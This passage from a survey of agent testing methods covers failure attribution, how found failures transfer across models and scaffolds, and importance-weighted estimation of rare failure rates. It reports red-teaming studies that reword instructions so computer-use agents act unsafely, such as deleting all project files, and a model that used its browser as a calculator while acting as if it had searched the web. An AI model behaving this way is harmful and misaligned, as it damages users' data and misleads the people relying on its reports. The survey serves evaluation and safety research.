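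AgentRx derives rules from tool definitions, any written policy and the run so far, and checks each step against them. For example, if the agent reports 11 available T-shirt options, one rule checks that number against the options in the tool's response. A judge then receives the list of violations and picks the critical step. The table compares AgentRx with a judge that has no such list, both using GPT-5.

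| Runs | Median steps | Step found, judge alone | Step found, AgentRx | Category found, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail orders | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 47.0% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 65.9% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 46.2% |
| Nine other task domains | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 59.3% |

Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% in finding the failure step, measured against an adapted version of the Who&When method, but the gain over a plain judge is only 2 to 13 percentage points. The AgentRx figures come from whichever variant did best on each kind of run. On the cloud incidents, that variant used a checklist of categories but no list of violations.

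A violation can also mislead the judge if it results from the original mistake. In one run, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on having the file. AgentRx instead attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the system much later, at step 51.

### Re-running the agent to check a cause

These methods infer causes from finished transcripts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that it's impossible to tell from a transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They want researchers to restore the agent's state partway through a run, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue.

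Their attempt to analyse an existing set of agent attacks illustrates the problem. The harmful content reached the agent through a service's response in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but the benchmark delivered it that way in 84.6% of the labelled task pairs. The first figure therefore mostly reflects the benchmark's design and doesn't show that service responses are the main danger. Similarly, a search that tries many long order lists would return many failures on long order lists.

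Some methods do re-run the agent. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step, re-runs everything after it, and holds the step responsible if at least one of several replacements leads to success. Like PAIRED's best-of-several estimate, this rule can make luck look like a real effect. If the agent would succeed in 25% of re-runs regardless of that step, five replacements would produce at least one success 76% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step and measures how the whole distribution of outcomes changes. This handles chance better, but the method's validation so far uses synthetic examples with known causes.

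Restoring the state correctly is also hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment and restored each one several times. The restored copies always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator that decided when a tool failed. Saving that position removed every difference. The final result was the same in every case, so checking only outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

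ProbeAgent's sibling tests run the agent again on new tasks that keep the suspected trigger. They don't remove the trigger or apply the proposed correction, which would test an explanation most directly.

### Faults in planning policies

For policies in simulators, a program can sometimes prove which decision was wrong. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes bugs from faults. A state is a bug if the policy may reach an unsafe condition from there although another policy could certainly avoid it. If a car accelerates into a wall, the state in which it turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug, even if that turn was fine. A fault is the decision that takes the agent from a state where some policy could certainly stay safe into one where that may no longer be true.

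The method starts with an unsafe run found by a fuzzer and works backwards from the end. At each state, a search algorithm tries to determine whether any policy could still guarantee safety, and it stores what it learns to use at earlier states. The best algorithm identified at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and almost always exactly one. This percentage isn't comparable with the accuracy of AgentRx or the Who&When methods, which measures agreement with human labels. Jain and colleagues' method proves each fault it reports, but only within a simulator that lists every possible result of every action. Like AIProbe's planner, it therefore doesn't suit most language-model agents.

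In the refund example, the shop would treat a refund on the wrong order as the unsafe condition. Until the agent issues the refund, it can still request the second page or ask the customer about the order number, so the fault is the refund call. Reports 1 to 6 and report 10 all have this fault, but report 10 has a different cause from the others and needs a different fix.

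## Whether failures carry over to other models and scaffolds

A developer who changes an agent's model or scaffold needs to know whether the new agent will fail in the same configurations as the old one. A failure found in agent A transfers to agent B if B fails in the same configuration, and the transfer rate from A to B is the share of failures found in A that transfer.

### Comparing the transfer rate with a baseline

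A transfer rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the second agent fails in random configurations, because it may fail often everywhere. Suppose a search finds 100 configurations in which agent A fails, and agent B fails in 40 of them. If B also fails in 35% of configurations drawn at random, little has transferred. With 100 random configurations, the 5-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be chance. But if B fails in only 2% of random configurations, it is 20 times as likely to fail in a configuration the search found as in a random one.

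The random configurations should cover the same settings as the search, and the tester should score them with the same oracle and number of runs. It also helps to rerun A on the configurations where it failed. If A's behaviour varies and it fails in only half of them the second time, a 40% transfer rate to B is close to the most a tester could expect.

The refund agent that reads one page fails in three of the eight combinations of page size and order count. An agent that reads two pages and then stops would fail only with 100 orders on pages of 10.

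| Direction | Transfer rate | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-page agent's failures, tried on the two-page agent | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 2.7 |
| Two-page agent's failure, tried on the one-page agent | 1 of 1 (100%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 2.7 |

The transfer rates differ by a factor of three, but dividing each by the receiving agent's overall failure rate gives the same ratio. The two ratios are always equal when each list is a fair sample of its agent's failures, because both equal the share of configurations where both agents fail divided by the product of their failure rates. If a strong agent's failures transfer to a weak agent more often than the reverse, the weak agent's higher failure rate may fully explain the difference.

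A tester can also bias the transfer rate by filtering the configurations before measuring it. Suppose the tester keeps only the 60 configurations where A failed and B succeeded, because these separate the two agents best. The transfer rate to B on that list is zero by construction. The aircraft stress tests that looked for encounters in which only one of two systems failed produce lists of this kind. The rule that Kang and colleagues used also does this, because it counts a crash only if a second policy completes the task. That rule is a sensible check that the task is possible, but it rules out any transfer to the second policy. Keeping only the configurations where both agents failed gives a rate of 100%. Measuring transfer on all of A's valid failures, and checking validity with a solver that isn't part of the comparison, avoids both errors.

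### Transfer between meeting assistants

In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether failures found on one model carry over to others. Their program searches for questions that a language model answers badly from a meeting transcript. One model uses earlier results to choose what kind of question to try next, another writes the question, and a judge scores the answer against the transcript. They ran the search separately against three OpenAI models, then put each failing question to the other two. The assistants they tested don't call tools, so the study is only indirect evidence about agents.

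| Direction | Transfer rate | Share of questions failed in the target's own search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-5.2-chat to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 51% to 54% | 10.1% and 15.3% | 3.3 to 5.3 |
| From the two weaker models to GPT-5.2-chat | 17% to 20% | 5.2% | 3.3 to 3.8 |

Most of the strong asymmetry in transfer that Khairy and colleagues describe seems to come from the weaker models failing more often, since the ratios to the baseline are much closer together than the transfer rates. The baseline comes from guided searches, which probably makes it too high and the ratios too low. In a test on five transcripts, the full search exposed failures in 7.1% of questions, compared with 2.9% when the kinds of question were chosen at random.

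The researchers also put all 1,047 questions to DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B. All five models failed on 124 questions (11.8%), compared with about 47 expected if their failures had been independent. Khairy and colleagues attribute these shared failures to the difficulty of the transcripts. Some may instead be errors by the judge. In a separate test, 85% of the failures it reported were real. A judge that misreads a passage is likely to reject correct answers about it from every model.

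The collected questions are also a poor way to rank the models. GPT-4.1 mini failed 76.4% of them and Llama 64.4%, but judging by the failure rates in the searches, roughly half were collected because GPT-4.1 mini failed them, and none because Llama did.

### Ordinary instructions replayed on computer-use agents

The closest study of agents is by Jones and colleagues, who searched for ordinary instructions that lead computer-use agents to do something unsafe. Their method, AutoElicit, changes the user's request and leaves the rest of the environment alone:

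1. A language model takes a task from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a virtual computer, and proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during it. It then rewords the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely.
2. Three models check that the new wording is realistic, has a safe interpretation and doesn't ask for the harm.
3. The agent attempts the task, and a judge reads a summary of the run.
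4. If the agent did nothing unsafe, a model studies the earlier attempts and rewords the instruction again. The search stops after 10 attempts.

One reworded instruction was for the agent to clean up untracked files before uploading a software project. The project had no saved history, so every file counted as untracked, and the agent deleted them all.

Jones and colleagues then replayed 117 instructions on other agents. People had confirmed that each instruction had made the original agent, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5, behave unsafely. Each new agent attempted each instruction three times, and the instruction counted as transferring if at least one run was unsafe.

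| Agent | All 117 instructions | 67 found against Opus | 50 found against Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-72B | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 49% | 57% | 38% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 47% | 51% | 42% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 44% | 45% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 48% | 32% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 38% | 51% | 20% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 35% | 43% | 24% |

These rates are high, but the any-of-three rule inflates them. Sonnet's 41% rate means that between 14% and 41% of its individual runs were unsafe, depending on how often the same instruction caused harm more than once.

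The study also lacks a baseline for most of the new agents. It kept only instructions whose original tasks had caused no harm in repeated runs, but it reports those runs only for Haiku and Operator, not for the other six agents in the table. An agent that acted unsafely in 10% of runs on the original tasks would have a 27% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. A stricter baseline would use rewordings that the search had not yet refined. Depending on the experiment, 14% to 31% of AutoElicit's successes came from the first rewording, so a reworded instruction can cause harm without any search against the agent.

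Every agent did worse on the instructions found against Opus. Jones and colleagues conclude that instructions that work on strong agents are more likely to work on weaker ones. But for the Opus search, the researchers chose starting points that had produced the most severe harms in Haiku. Those starting points had already worked on one agent, which could explain some or all of the difference.

The study also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 60 of these severe starting points. The automatic judge reported unsafe behaviour in 80% of those involving basic system tasks and 70% of those involving several applications, compared with 93% and 90% for Opus 4.5 under the same settings. Each starting point got a new search of up to 10 attempts, so the results show that a search can still find failures of this kind in the newer model, but not whether the old instructions still work. Human reviewers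 upheld 79.5% of the judge's reports they checked on Haiku and Opus 4.5.

### The same source of noise for 24 models

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted the problems in logs of real use into user noise, such as contradictory requests, and tool noise, such as failed calls and incomplete responses. They had a language model generate both kinds of noise while an agent worked, and tuned that model's prompt to lower one reference agent's score as far as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They then froze the prompt and used it to test 24 models.

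Scores fell by 20.8% on average. The table shows success rates for six of the models on τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench.

| Model | No noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70% | 57% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 61% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 73% | 57% | 65% |
| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 87% | 56% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 37% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 30% | 50% |

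Wang and colleagues expect noise that disrupts a strong agent to disrupt others too. They give o3 as their example of a reference agent, yet tool noise lowered o3's score by only 19%, the smallest drop of any model on this benchmark, while GPT-4.1's score fell 46%. If they tuned the noise against o3, the tuning doesn't seem to have exploited weaknesses specific to o3, and weaker models may lose more under any noise. Testing this would require running every model with noise from the untuned prompt. If that noise also lowered scores by a fifth, the tuning would have added nothing that transferred.

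The prompt is the same for every model, but the generator writes its noise in response to each agent's calls, so two agents that take different paths receive different alterations. Average scores also can't show whether the same tasks failed. Two models that both fall from 70 successes to 50 out of 100 tasks might have lost the same 20 tasks or 20 different ones.

Broad patterns were more consistent across models than individual failures. On τ²-bench, tool noise hurt every model more than user noise did. For most models tested, noise in the middle of a run also did more damage than noise at the start or end. A developer could therefore use one agent's results to decide which kinds of condition to test first in another, even without knowing which individual failures will recur.

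### Finding out why a failure transfers

Two agents may fail in the same configuration because their models had similar training, because they share a scaffold, or because the task is hard for any agent. Testing each explanation requires a different experiment.

| Possible reason | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training | Keep the scaffold and change the model, using models from the same developer and from others | Transfer is higher between models from the same developer |
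| Shared scaffold | Keep the model and change the scaffold | The failure disappears |
| A task that is hard for any agent | Try models and scaffolds that have nothing in common, and add a reference solver | All the agents fail, and the solver shows whether the task is possible |

Suppose a scaffold shortens every tool response to save space and cuts off the marker for the next page of orders. A tester collects model 1's failures under this scaffold and replays them on four combinations of model and scaffold.

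| Failure rate on the replayed configurations | Scaffold that shortens responses | Scaffold that keeps them whole |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 75% | 15% |

A tester who changed only the model would see 75% transfer and might conclude that both models handle long lists poorly. Changing the scaffold shows that most of the failures come from the missing marker. Each of the four model-scaffold combinations also needs its own baseline on random configurations, because a scaffold can raise or lower the failure rate on all configurations.

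Jones and colleagues ran all their agents in OSWorld's default scaffold, so their replay can't show whether a weakness lies in the models or the scaffold. *Failure as a Process* (2026) ran seven models under each of three coding scaffolds. Pass rates ranged from 19% to 45% across the 21 combinations, and both the model and the scaffold made a substantial difference. Misuse of information, which the paper calls an "epistemic" error, was the most common cause of failure in every combination and accounted for 44% to 80% of failed runs. But agents can make the same broad kind of error on different tasks, so this is weaker evidence that failures carry over than a replay of particular failures would be.

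Repairs can also show whether a fault lies in the model or the scaffold. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that improve their own software and share what they learn. The best of these agents was also tested with other GPT and Claude models, and each time it outperformed the original agent using the same model. The improvements came mainly from changes to workflow and tool use, not from prompts written for a particular model. This suggests that some faults in the original scaffold had held back all of the models, although the experiment didn't replay individual failures.

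Related agents seem to fail alike more often. Huang and colleagues found a shared failure mode in 4 of 9 pairs of agents that differed only in model version or only in scaffold, compared with 26 of 181 other pairs. Nine pairs are too few to tell whether model version or scaffold matters more.

### Reusing a list of failures after an upgrade

Suppose the old model fails in 1,000 of 10,000 configurations and the new one in 500, and they share 180 failures. A developer who replays the old list sees the new model fail 18% of it, close to the 17% to 20% that Khairy and colleagues measured when they tested GPT-5.2-chat on older models' failures. But the upgrade halved the failure rate rather than cutting it by 82%, because 320 of the new model's 500 failures aren't on the old list.

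The list is still a good place to start, because replaying it finds 180 failures in 1,000 runs, while 1,000 random configurations would expose about 50. A developer could then run a new search for failures that the old list can't contain, and use a random sample to compare the two models' overall failure rates.

If the agents' results vary between runs, the developer should also replay the list of failed configurations on the old model. Otherwise the new model gets credit for passing configurations that the old one failed only by chance.

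Replaying isn't always much cheaper than searching again. In Jones and colleagues' study, replaying an instruction three times exposed unsafe behaviour 35% to 54% of the time, or 0.12 to 0.18 failures per run. The new searches against Opus 4.5 began from promising starting points, needed about four runs each and produced 0.13 to 0.22 human-confirmed failures per run. This comparison is rough because the agents and instructions differed. The saving is clearer when the tester searches against a cheap model and replays the results on an expensive one. Jones and colleagues suggest searching against open models, because most of their budget went on running the agents.

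Upgrades often change the model and the scaffold together. If the developer replays the list of failures on the new model in both the old and new scaffolds, the failures that occur only in the old one are probably due to that scaffold. They could return if someone later runs the new model in the old scaffold.

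## Whether found failures represent ordinary use

A list of failures can help with an upgrade even if no customer ever encounters the conditions on it. To understand what the list means for customers, a developer has to distinguish three claims that a search might support: that a failure exists, that a particular failure is the most likely one, and that failures occur at a certain rate.

### Existence, likeliest failure and rate

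*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks in testing systems such as cars and aircraft. Falsification looks for any failure, most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable failing run, and failure probability estimation estimates how often the system fails.

| Claim | Refund example | What the tester needs |
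|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | With 100 orders and pages of 10, the agent refunds the wrong order | One valid failing run |
| This failure is the likeliest | 20 orders with pages of 10, at 1.8% of requests | The relative frequency of the failures, and a search that missed none more common |
| Failures occur at this rate | 2.3% of requests | The usage distribution, and the agent's failure rate across it |

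A single run can show that a failure exists, but a few clean runs can't rule failures out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no problems doesn't show that the risk is low. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests, a tester needs about 300,000 random requests without a failure.

The frequency of the most likely failure is also a poor estimate of how often the agent fails overall. If an agent failed in 1,000 configurations that each made up 0.01% of requests, the most likely failure would occur in 0.01% of requests, but the agent would fail in 10% of them.

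To calculate the failure rate in ordinary use, the tester multiplies each configuration's share of use by the agent's failure rate in that configuration and adds up the results. Half a percent of customers have 100 orders and 4.5% have 20. The agent fails for both groups, or 5% of customers, in the 40% of deployments that show 10 orders per page. In the other 60%, it fails only for the 0.5% with 100 orders. The overall failure rate is therefore 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 0.5%, or 2.3%, compared with 37.5% in a search that draws the eight combinations equally often.

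Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs a system receives in use its operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites a case in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of users' questions resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, the model would be right about 87% of the time. With those shares reversed, it would be right about 59% of the time. The case comes from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which used benchmarks as stand-ins for real use and acknowledged that they don't suit actual deployments.

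### Weighting a search by usage

A tester who knows the usage distribution can recover the real rate from a search that ignored it. Let p(x) be the share of real use that falls in configuration x, q(x) the probability that the search draws x, and f(x) the agent's failure rate in x. The real rate is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all configurations. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

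rate = sum of q(x) × [f(x) × p(x)/q(x)]

Multiplying each value by its probability of being drawn and summing the results gives the average over draws. The tester can therefore run the search, score each run 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, multiply each score by p(x)/q(x), and average the results. This method is called importance weighting, and p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. The table applies it to the search that draws the eight refund combinations equally often.

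| Combination | Share of use | Share of search | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 orders, pages of 10 | 1.8% | 12.5% | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| 100 orders, pages of 10 | 0.2% | 12.5% | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 100 orders, pages of 50 | 0.3% | 12.5% | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| The five where the agent succeeds | 97.7% | 62.5% | 0.216 to 3.36 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.184. Dividing by eight gives 0.023, or 2.3%.

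The weighted search is also more precise than drawing requests in realistic proportions, because more of its runs produce failures. After 800 runs, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.53 for realistic sampling. Realistic sampling would need about ten times as many runs to match that.

The best possible search would draw only the failing combinations, in proportion to their use. Every run would then fail with a weight of 0.023, so a single run would give the exact answer. Corso and colleagues point out that nobody can build this search, because it requires knowing the failure rate in advance, but practical methods approximate it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) worked out the best search when an agent fails only some of the time in a configuration. It draws each configuration in proportion to its share of use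 multiplied by the square root of the agent's failure rate there. If two configurations are equally common and the agent fails in 100% of runs in one and 4% in the other, the best search draws the first one five times as often, even though its failure rate is 25 times as high.

Importance weighting requires the tester to know q(x), the probability that the search chooses configuration x, which is difficult with most guided searches. A mutation fuzzer, for example, chooses each configuration based on earlier runs and normally records only the configuration, so the tester can't calculate the weight. The fuzzer's results can still show that failures exist, and the tester can estimate the failure rate from a separate sample.

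### Where the weights go wrong

The most common problem is that the tester doesn't know the usage distribution. In the refund example, the failure rate is 0.5% plus 4.5% times the share of deployments with pages of 10. The rate would be 1.4% if that share were 20% instead of 40%, and 3.65% if it were 70%. A tester who finds pages of 10 in 20 of 50 deployments can say only that the share is probably between 28% and 54%, so the failure rate is probably between 1.7% and 2.9%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) proposes including this kind of uncertainty in the final figure for systems of several language-model agents. Its method divides requests into groups of similar difficulty, counts the groups in a usage log, and reports an interval that narrows as the log grows.

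Logs have gaps too. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* notes that some important groups of tasks may appear only rarely, and that the feedback developers record may be selective. More test runs don't solve these problems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes gaps in evidence about rare failures that more data can close from those it can't. A wrong guess about page sizes is a gap that more data can't close.

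The weights also can't correct for configurations that the search never draws. Suppose the search leaves out customers with 20 orders. The weighted average is then 0.5% instead of 2.3%, and none of the runs looks wrong. But the weights should average 1 over all draws, and here they would average 0.955, which shows that the search missed 4.5% of use. The true rate must therefore lie between 0.5% and 5.0%. This check doesn't reveal conditions that are missing from the usage distribution itself, such as a page size that no log has recorded. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that search may never be thorough enough to find every catastrophic behaviour, and proposes estimating the probability of such behaviour without first finding an input that causes it.

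A few very large weights can make the estimate unreliable even if the search can draw every configuration. Suppose the search draws the combination of 20 orders and pages of 10 only once in 1,000 tests, although it makes up 1.8% of use, so its weight is 18. In 100 tests, the search has a 90% chance of never drawing it, and the estimate is then about 0.5%. If the search draws it once, that run alone adds 18 percentage points to the estimate. The estimates average 2.3% over many repetitions, but no single one is close to that. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

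A small effective sample size is one warning sign. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 99 tests have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 18, the 100 tests carry about as much information as 32 equally weighted ones. A common remedy is to draw some tests directly from the usage distribution. If a tenth of the tests are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10.

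### Finding one failure and measuring all of them

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared how many episodes it takes to find a failure with how many it takes to measure the failure rate. They tested policies that drove a simulated car and kept a simulated humanoid standing. The humanoid policy failed about once in 110,000 episodes, so a search would have almost no failures to learn from. They therefore trained a predictor on records of earlier, weaker versions of the policy, which failed more often. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions and ran the policy on the one with the highest predicted risk. To measure the rate, they drew conditions from the simulator's normal distribution, kept the riskier ones more often, and weighted the results to correct for this. The table shows the episode counts.

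| Task | Driving, random | Driving, predictor | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median policy) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the rate to within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The researchers report median savings of 198 times and 3,100 times for finding a failure, but only 14 times and 34 times for estimating the failure rate. The savings are smaller for the rate because the search has to reach every weak spot, not just one. On the humanoid, measuring the rate with the predictor took about 450 times as many episodes as finding the first failure.

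Random testing was also poor at choosing between policies. It found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid policy, so it couldn't rank those 36. The weighted method picked a policy that was more than three times as reliable. But the starting poses came from the simulator's own distribution, so these rates measure how often the policy falls in the simulator, not how often a real robot would fall.

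A developer could use the same approach on the refund agent, starting from logged requests. Suppose a simple rule flags every request with more orders than fit on a page, and it flags 230 of 10,000 logged requests. The developer runs all 230 and a random one in 20 of the rest, about 720 runs in total. To estimate the failure rate, the developer counts each failure among the flagged requests once and each failure among the others 20 times, then divides the sum by 10,000. The sample includes unflagged requests because the rule may miss some causes of failure. For example, if the agent also failed on requests with unusual date formats, the unflagged requests could still reveal the fault.

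Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied importance weighting to ordinary errors by language models. They took school maths problems, replaced the names and numbers with variables, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. The errors clustered around particular values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's errors came from versions where 2/7 of the balls were blue. In a problem about sweetening coffee, 86% of another model's errors came from versions with one cup of water, where the model tended to convert cups to teaspoons without being asked to.

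Because of this clustering, Kim and colleagues could sample the failure-prone values more often and then use weights to correct for the oversampling. They used the cross-entropy method, which refits the search to the failures found in each round. Uesato and colleagues had rejected this method for their policies because a pass/fail signal with one failure in 110,000 episodes provides too few failures to refit on. Errors were more common in the maths problems, often between 0.03% and 3%, so there were enough failures for refitting.

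At best, the method needed 156 times fewer model answers than uniform sampling for the same precision. Most other savings were between 1 and 17 times, and there was practically no saving on a problem where the same model erred 2.6% of the time. The researchers scored each problem by a majority vote over several answers, which filters out chance errors. The 156-fold saving came with 16 votes, and with 4 votes on the same problem the method saved almost nothing (1.06 times). An agent that issues a refund after one attempt is closer to the case with few votes.

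These estimates also weight every version of a problem equally, so they aren't failure rates in ordinary use. If questions with 2/7 came up a tenth as often in practice as in the test, the juggling problem's error rate would fall by about three-quarters.

### Rare answers to the same request

A failure can be rare because the configuration is rare, or because the agent seldom fails in a common one. Recent work on language models mostly concerns the second case, estimating the probability that a model's answer to a fixed request is harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* draws answers from deliberately unsafe versions of the model and reweights them to match the original. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in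 Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids a second model by sampling from the original and repeatedly shifting effort toward unfinished answers that look likely to end badly.

Shortcuts of this kind can miss a type of failure. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* mixes a small model with an unsafe version of it, then extrapolates to estimate how often the original behaves harmfully. A commenter objected that if the unsafe version always uses one particular insult, the extrapolation tracks that insult and misses other insults the original model might use.

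Even an exact estimate of the failure rate on one request covers only that request. To work out how many failures it adds in ordinary use, the tester also needs to know how common the request is. If the refund agent issues a double refund in 1 of 10,000 answers to a certain complaint, and that complaint makes up 2% of requests, it accounts for 2 double refunds per million requests.

### Forecasting from a small sample

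A company may want to know about a million requests when it can afford to test a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the larger number from the smaller one. They give each request an elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is informative even when no sampled answer shows the behaviour, because a request with a 5% chance is a warning and one with a 0.001% chance isn't. The forecast has four steps:

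1. Draw a sample of requests from the same distribution as real use, and estimate each one's elicitation probability.
2. Convert each probability P into the score −log(−log P), which keeps the order but stretches the extremes.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them against the logarithm of how rare each one is.
4. Extend the line to rarer requests and convert the scores back to probabilities.

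Suppose the worst 1 in 100 requests to the refund agent has an elicitation probability of 1%, and the worst 1 in 1,000 has 10%. The line then implies that each time requests become ten times rarer, the probability rises to the square root of its previous value. It would be about 32% for the worst 1 in 10,000 and about 56% for the worst 1 in 100,000.

Jones, Tong and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with forecasts up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. When they used 900 requests to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings in their main test of worst requests, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. In a test without hostile users, they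 forecast how often a model given various job roles would pick a misaligned option in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

The forecast assumes that the test sample and real use share a distribution, so its input can't come from a guided search. The ten worst requests from a fuzzer would reflect how extensively the fuzzer had searched, and a line fitted to them would not describe customer use. The forecast also fails when the sample lacks some rare kind of request. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, scoring how likely a reply was to open with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a closely related paper, explains that the forecast normally errs on the high side, which is safer, unless the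 sample is missing a rare and severe failure mode.

These results concern single answers. For agents that take many steps, *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that shifts test runs toward rare, serious failures as results come in. It reports that agent benchmarks still spread their runs evenly, and that none of the earlier rare-event methods it reviews was used to study language-model agents. There is therefore little evidence on agents' rare failures in ordinary use.

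### Known failures against a sample of real traffic

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares two ways of forecasting a model's misbehaviour after release. For the first, the researchers drew real ChatGPT conversations at random, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers graded real traffic in the same way. They compared these forecasts with those from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

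The Challenging Prompts cover only disallowed content. Among the kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, while the Challenging Prompts did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Across all kinds of misbehaviour that changed that much, the random sample was right 84% of the time. The prompts' poor result isn't surprising, because they record earlier models' mistakes, and a new model can improve on all of them and still make new mistakes elsewhere.

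The random sample gave useful but rough estimates of the rates. Over three releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale and were usually within a factor of two to five of each other. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would match the previous model's worked about as well overall. The simulation was better mainly when the rates changed.

Its worst error was in forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace this and most of their other large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. An accurate copy of the tools may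 therefore matter more than perfectly current usage data when testing an agent.

They also tested the approach on about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI staff, using a language model to simulate the tools. A second model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had the original conversation, the matching version of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

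The study is limited evidence about benign failures. OpenAI tested its own method, the ChatGPT sample excluded business customers and conversations with attachments, and most of the misbehaviour is unlike an agent failing to read a second page. Random samples also miss rare events. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky kinds of conversation and correcting for it afterwards, which is another use of importance weighting.

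### The argument that found failures are curiosities

A sceptical developer could argue as follows:

1. A search returns configurations because the agent fails in them, whether or not they occur in use.
2. Most possible configurations almost never occur, so most of the failures found will be ones that almost never occur.
3. A failure that almost never occurs does little harm.
4. Work on such failures takes time from common ones, and can make the agent worse at ordinary tasks.

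A search for failures can return common configurations as well as rare ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues note that optimising for a behaviour can turn up cases too rare ever to come up in practice, but in the refund example, the most common failing combination is one of the three that an unweighted search returns. A tester can also make the search account for ordinary use by drawing configurations from logs or by rewarding likely ones, as adaptive stress testing does.

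Most possible configurations almost never occur, but many rare ones can add up to a high failure rate. A failure in one rare configuration shows that the problem is rare only if few other configurations fail for the same reason.

The harm done by rare failures depends on their consequences. If an agent issues an unnecessary $40 refund in 1 of 1,000 runs, the loss averages $40 per 1,000 runs. If it deletes records worth $50,000 in 1 of 100,000 runs, the loss averages $500 per 1,000 runs. Failures that are both rare and mild do little harm, and many of the failures on a long list will be of this kind.

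The objection about wasted effort has some experimental support, since the walking robot that Kang and colleagues retrained on crashes found by search did not clearly improve in random configurations. The best reply is to fix the causes of failures instead of training on individual cases. For example, a refund agent that has been fixed to request every page no longer fails in any of the listed configurations, or in others with long lists that no search has tried.

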